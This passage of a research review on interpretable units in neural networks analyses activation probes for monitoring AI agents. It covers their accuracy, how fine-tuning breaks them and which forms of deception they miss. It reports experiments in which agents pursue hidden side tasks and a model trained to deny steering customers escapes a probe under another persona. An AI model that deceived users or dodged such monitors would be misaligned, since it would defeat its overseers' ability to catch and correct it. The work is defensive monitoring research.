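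Neither comparison shows whether Mamba's units are more or less dedicated than a transformer's. One reason to check is that each part of Mamba's state fades at its own rate, much like the memory of an LSTM unit with its own forget gate. If gates make dedicated units more likely for concepts that must last for different lengths of time, Mamba's state should contain some, and the parts that fade most slowly would be the best candidates.

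### The largest models

Most of this evidence comes from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Herbst and colleagues included some larger models in their comparison of mixture-of-experts models, but lacked the computing power to test the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expect their findings to hold for those models because their routing is similarly sparse. The few results on model size are less encouraging for single neurons. OpenAI found that its descriptions of neurons got worse as models grew, and softmax linear units helped least in the largest model tested, at about 50 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues could keep weight-sparse models interpretable only at a far smaller scale.

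OpenAI suspected that later layers are harder to describe, but Choi and colleagues found that in Llama the average description score fell only until layer 11 of 32 and then rose. The two methods differed too much to compare the results directly, so it is unclear whether neurons in large models are harder to describe or OpenAI's early method was too weak.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to describing neurons. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million SAE features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that rate, describing the neurons of a model with 100 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $40,000, excluding the computation needed to record their activations. Access is a bigger problem because outside researchers can't record the neurons of a model whose weights are private. Anthropic had access to Claude 3 Sonnet,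 its own model, but its work described SAE features, so it remains unclear how interpretable that model's individual neurons are.

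## What this predicts for monitoring AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the result. An internal monitor turns the agent's activations into a warning signal. The signal must accurately separate harmful steps from harmless ones, keep working after the model is trained further, and cover every form of the harmful behaviour. Single units, linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have different weaknesses for each requirement.

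### Accuracy

A probe that combines units can correct for a unit's other meanings. Suppose unit 1 responds to deception and to fiction, with activation $d + f$, and unit 2 responds only to fiction, with activation $f$. A monitor that uses only unit 1 raises an alarm at every short story, but the probe $u_1 - u_2$ equals $d$ exactly. A single unit can work as well as the probe only if it responds almost exclusively to one concept, which most neurons in language models don't do.

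Developers therefore use probes that read whole layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse probes now running in Google's Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares seven probe designs, including ones from Google and OpenAI, and none of the seven reads a single unit.

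Alfano and colleagues trained a probe to detect users who misuse a large language model called Beam for cyberattacks. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small memory at every token, so its score depends on the earlier conversation. They divided agent transcripts into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the harmless transcripts in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. A text monitor using another language model, Kimi K3, detected 72.7%. Some of the gap is explained by the probe's specialised training, which Kimi K3 lacked. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

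At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, the probe would raise about 5,600 false alarms in a million sessions and at most 1,000 correct ones, so most of its alarms would be false. The monarch butterfly unit had the same problem, which a more selective readout reduces but doesn't eliminate.

Deception is harder to label than cyber misuse. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoided the question of intent by looking for statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds. To monitor an agent, they inserted a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe then compared the activations for the answers "No" and "Yes".

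They tested this on agents instructed to complete a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful step scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The text monitors did not have access to the agents' written reasoning, which might have helped them considerably.

On most of the larger models, simple linear probes scored within 0.05 of the best design. But on Kimi K3 they reached only 0.89, while probes that combined many layers and tokens reached 0.98. A single direction is therefore often a good readout, but some of the information can be spread over several layers and tokens.

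The evidence on SAEs is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a test on an artificial bioweapons dataset in which probes that used SAE features sometimes beat ordinary probes when the SAE probes combined several tokens. It also cites a later study in which SAE probes did better. Because SAEs lose some information, ordinary probes should do better when labelled examples are plentiful, and SAE features should help most when there are few.

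### Stability under further training

If an update to the model changes a layer's activations $h$ by $\Delta$, the score $w \cdot h$ of a linear probe changes by $w \cdot \Delta$. Only the part of $\Delta$ along $w$ affects the score, no matter how large the rest is, and even a small change along $w$ can ruin the probe.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, one with about two billion parameters and one with about seven billion, then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes on the updated models' activations. Some updates were forms of quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. Others were forms of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to the weights.

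| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 of AUC | Probes left with an AUC below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large losses in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that recognised requests the model should refuse.

The information had usually moved rather than disappeared, because new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss. Duan also repaired the old probes without any labels. The method runs the same text through both models and finds a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that turn the new activations $h'$ back into the old ones:

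$$h \approx Ah' + b$$

The old probe then reads $Ah' + b$. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes decayed faster in models that were still training. Their performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, and a map of the same kind restored it in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for only about half of the change, so the representation had also stretched or sheared.

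Not every update causes such damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work after distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, even though the activations rotate. Its preliminary check of models trained further by reinforcement learning found almost no change in their activations. These results can be consistent with Duan's, because the total amount of rotation does not determine how much the activations change along a particular probe's direction.

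The work on privileged bases suggests that a dedicated MLP unit will become unreliable less often than a probe on the residual stream, because training can rotate the residual stream more freely than an MLP layer. Duan's probes were all on the residual stream, so repeating the experiment with MLP units would test this prediction directly. Most of the universal neurons in GPT-2 stayed universal as training went on, which gives the prediction some indirect support.

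Fine-tuning might also give a unit a second meaning without changing its response to the first, so that it still detects deception but also responds to something harmless. A rotation would not reveal this failure. An SAE relies on directions, so one trained on the residual stream should become outdated much as a probe does, with many features affected at once. The same kind of map should repair it. Both statements about SAEs are predictions.

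### Completeness

A probe can be accurate on the examples its designers collected and still miss other forms of the same behaviour. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal deception probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they chose the matching probes after seeing the results, but their tests on artificial data suggest that it is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance.

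*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes confused lying with negation. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are both false, but a probe trained on only one of these forms may fail on the other. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes that worked on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

These failures are expected if networks separate the things that later layers must distinguish. People find "deception" a useful category, but training favors a single representation of it only if some later step treats all deception alike. If inventing a source, hiding a mistake and bluffing in a game lead to different continuations, the network can use a separate direction for each. This predicts that single units for deception in general will be rare, and that units or directions for particular kinds of deception will be more common. An SAE could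 list several of these, but a researcher would still have to find all the relevant entries.

A readout can also be incomplete because the relevant state is not active. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the instructions described the user as a business customer, their probe caught 94% of the false denials, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. When the instructions described the user as on the free tier, the model behaved normally and gave the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" its denial. A monitor that checks the model in a harmless setting may therefore find nothing, even if the model would misbehave with another customer.

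### Models that write less down

The agents in these studies, such as Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, write out reasoning between their actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning. Three designs would move more of an agent's working state from text into activations, where a monitor would depend entirely on its readout of those activations.

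A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a word. In the simplest form, each pass adds to the state:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + F(h_k)$$

Martin's failed replication showed that recurrence alone does not always produce dedicated units, so looping gives no reason to expect them in the state $h$. They are more likely among the MLP units inside $F$. But those units are reused on every pass, so the capacity account predicts that concepts will share units more than in an ordinary model, which has separate layers for each stage.

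However, looping may make probes more reusable. Information in $h$ stays along the same direction unless $F$ changes it, and $F$ applies the same weights to $h$ on every pass. A probe trained on one pass should therefore often work on the next. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, the direction that encodes an item can change at every step.

A model with a continuous chain of thought produces a series of vectors where an ordinary model would write words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) defines the step as

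$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the last hidden state, $e_{t+1}$ is the next input, and $g$ either copies the state or applies a learned function. If $g$ copies or is linear, no activation function acts on the vector between steps. The analysis of rotations then predicts that concepts in a continuous thought will have directions but no particular tendency to have their own units. A training algorithm such as Adam could still make some of the axes special.

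External memory slots are vectors that a model stores outside its layers and reads back later. A typical read is a weighted average,

$$r = \sum_i \alpha_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the content of slot $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the attention it receives. Swapping two slots changes nothing if their addresses move with them, but mixing their contents would make it impossible to retrieve one without the other. Within a slot, by contrast, the weights that write and read the content can undo any rotation. The prediction is that a single number, $\alpha_i$, will show which slot the model is using, while finding out what the slot contains will take a probe. Slots should also reduce the pressure for dedicated units that Bowers's group attributes to holding several items in one layer, because each item can have its own slot.

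### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence that an agent can be read unit by unit comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, and planning ahead helps. Two research groups studied recurrent networks that learned the game by trial and error. The networks have three layers, each with 32 channels and gates like those of an LSTM. A channel is a single unit copied across every square of the board. The networks run all three layers three times before each move.

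In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read the plan one square at a time. A probe used the 32 activations at a square to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

They then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network choose a longer route than it otherwise would. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels that tested the player's own route and 80.6% of levels that tested a box's route. Adding random directions of the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of these levels, respectively. The network therefore uses information along the probes' directions.

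Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a probe was not even necessary. They inspected all 96 channels of a similar network and could read much of the plan directly:

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| A box's movement in one direction | 20 |
| The player's movement in one direction | 10 |
| Movement in two or more directions combined | 29 |
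| The player's next move | 8 |
| The position of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

If the channel for "right" is active at a square, it represents a plan to push a box right when the box reaches that square. To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what some channels had stored from earlier steps while letting them respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 channels for movement reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the movement channels reduced it by 41.3%.

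Changing the channels also controlled the network better than changing the directions found by probes. For box movements, changing the channels produced a different move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe directions. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Such a probe can predict well in familiar situations but fail when the correlation breaks, which is a reason to read a dedicated unit when one exists.

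The channels are not strictly dedicated. Each direction has between three and six channels for boxes, almost a third of all the channels combine directions, and about a fifth have no label. But several of the duplicates differ in timing, with some storing moves for the next few steps and others storing moves for much later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the second move is stored in a long-term channel and passes to a short-term one after the first box has gone.

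This fits the earlier argument about gates and concepts with different lifetimes but does not test it, since the researchers did not compare the network with one that had no gates. Other factors also favour dedicated units here. The copied channels match the squares of the board from the start, so the network does not have to learn a code for position, and 96 channels are plenty for four directions. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, had similar channels.

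Language agents have far more possible plans and no board to organise them, so single units should reveal their plans less often. The best places to look should be parts of a model that have gates and many units relative to the number of things they have to track.

Even if every unit were labelled perfectly, a monitor that reads an agent's plan too early may report something the agent will never do. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the plan improves when the network gets extra computation. Bush and colleagues made their network wait for five steps, which gave it 15 additional passes, and the plan they decoded came steadily closer to what the network eventually did. Some early plans led to dead ends, and the network later abandoned them.

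### Many candidates in one vector

A continuous thought can hold more than one possibility at a time. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied the problem of finding which of two places can be reached from a starting point by following one-way links. They proved that a transformer with two layers can solve it if its thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

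where $V_c$ is the set of places within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the direction for place $v$.

Suppose A leads to B and C, and both of these lead to D. After one step, the thought is $(u_A + u_B + u_C)/\sqrt{3}$, and after two it is $(u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D)/2$. The vector includes both B and C, whereas a written chain of thought would have to try one of them first. Zhu and colleagues call this superposition, but it differs from feature superposition because all the directions in their proof are at right angles, which also makes the sum unambiguous.

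A monitor can check for D by multiplying the thought by $u_D$, which gives 0 after one step and 0.5 after two. With a fixed threshold, though, the check becomes less reliable as the search widens. Each place contributes $1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$, so a threshold of 0.3 would miss every place once the thought contained 12 of them. The vector also records places but not routes, so it is the same whether the model would go to D through B or C.

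The proof does use dedicated units, in the network's MLP layer. This layer rotates the thought vector so that each hidden unit receives the signal for exactly one place, removes signals that are too weak, and rotates the result back. If trained networks work the same way, a monitor that examined only the thought vector would find directions, while one that examined the inside of the MLP would find a unit for each place. This prediction comes from the proof. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues examined the thoughts and the attention patterns.

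Those experiments supported the account. A trained two-layer network solved nearly all the problems with continuous thoughts, but only about 75% with written ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its continuous thoughts pointed more towards reachable places than unreachable ones, and most of all towards places on the correct route. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified model, in which training limits how strongly attention favours any one continuation, so the network keeps several possibilities open.

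This may not carry over to language models that start from ordinary training. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found signs of several candidates only in networks trained with continuous thoughts from the beginning. Removing the thoughts from one such network, which had two layers, cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. In four pretrained models adapted to the same kind of task, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Those models seemed to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it through the thoughts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise concluded that such thoughts act mainly as placeholders, since changing them had little effect.

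Width mattered more than depth in the networks trained from scratch. At about 15 million parameters, a network with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96% accuracy, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72%. We would expect this if each candidate needs its own direction.

The pretrained models are harder to monitor. A probe on their thoughts might find the answer, which would suggest that the probe was capturing the reasoning, even though most of the computation had happened elsewhere. A complete monitor would also have to cover the positions where the model processes the question.

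### Units dedicated by design

A developer who wants a dedicated unit can try to create one during training. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which controls which part of a network learns from each example by blocking weight changes everywhere else. They used it to train an autoencoder to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its compressed layer and 5 to 9 in the other. In a language model, they directed what it learned about the word "California" into one dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also came to affect related words that they had not selected. The method can therefore give a concept a location, but the concept stored there can be broader than its label.

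Concept bottleneck models use labels more directly. They contain a layer in which each unit is trained to predict a concept chosen by people, and the output depends on that layer. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the design for images in 2020, and Chung-En Sun and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024. No list of labels covers everything a model needs to write text, so the version for text generation also has unlabelled units.

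Dingeto tested a way to make chosen content readable without reserving units for it. The method, called RECAP, trains linear readouts together with the model and adds their errors to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{language-modelling loss} + w \times \text{readout loss}$$

In the language model Pythia-160M, the concepts tested were whether particular words were present. With 64 words, newly trained probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on the model with RECAP, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a model without it. The model with RECAP predicted text almost as well as before. RECAP gives concepts reliable directions rather than their own units, and the presence of a word is a far simpler concept than deception.

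A labelled readout can have a low loss even when it fails to detect its concept. This happened in one version with 512 rare words, where new probes found no sign of the words in the activations. The readouts had learned to output "absent" every time, which is right 99% of the time for a word that occurs in 1% of inputs. Giving "present" and "absent" equal weight in the loss solved the problem but made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

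Other proposals have gone further than the evidence for them. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, describes language models with a "locality dial" that moves them between localist and distributed codes. The proposal divides the positions in a text into blocks and penalises the attention weights for each block. If the right block already outscores the others by a margin $\delta$, with $n$ positions outside it and an attention temperature $\tau$, the share of attention that goes elsewhere is at most

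$$\frac{n\,e^{-\delta/\tau}}{1 + n\,e^{-\delta/\tau}}$$

For 1,000 outside positions, this is about 4% if $\delta/\tau$ is 10 and 87% if it is 5. The result assumes the margin and does not show that training will produce it. It also concerns which positions the model attends to, not what its units represent. The penalty depends on the overall size of each block of weights, and rotating the units within an attention head leaves that size unchanged. The earlier argument about rotations therefore predicts that the dial alone would not give concepts their own units.

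In all these designs, units other than the labelled one may also encode its concept. Suppose training forces unit 1 to equal $d$, the strength of deception, while units 2 and 3 have activations $d+q$ and $d-q$. Later layers can recover $d$ by averaging units 2 and 3, and ignore unit 1. Unit 1 would then pass every test of selectivity, but silencing it would not change the output. If the model later encounters a kind of deception that the labels did not cover, units 2 and 3 may carry it to the output while unit 1 stays at zero.

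Forcing all information through labelled units would close this route, but a unit with graded activation can carry extra information in its exact value. For example, a unit for "contains a question" might take the value 0.90 for questions about chemistry and 0.95 for all others. Someone reading the label would take both values to mean "yes", but a later layer can respond differently to each.

A developer can check for the first problem with the usual tests for duplicates, which are ablating the labelled unit and training a probe on the remaining units. Both tests should be easier in weight-sparse models. If the probe can still detect the concept, low activation in the labelled unit is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.
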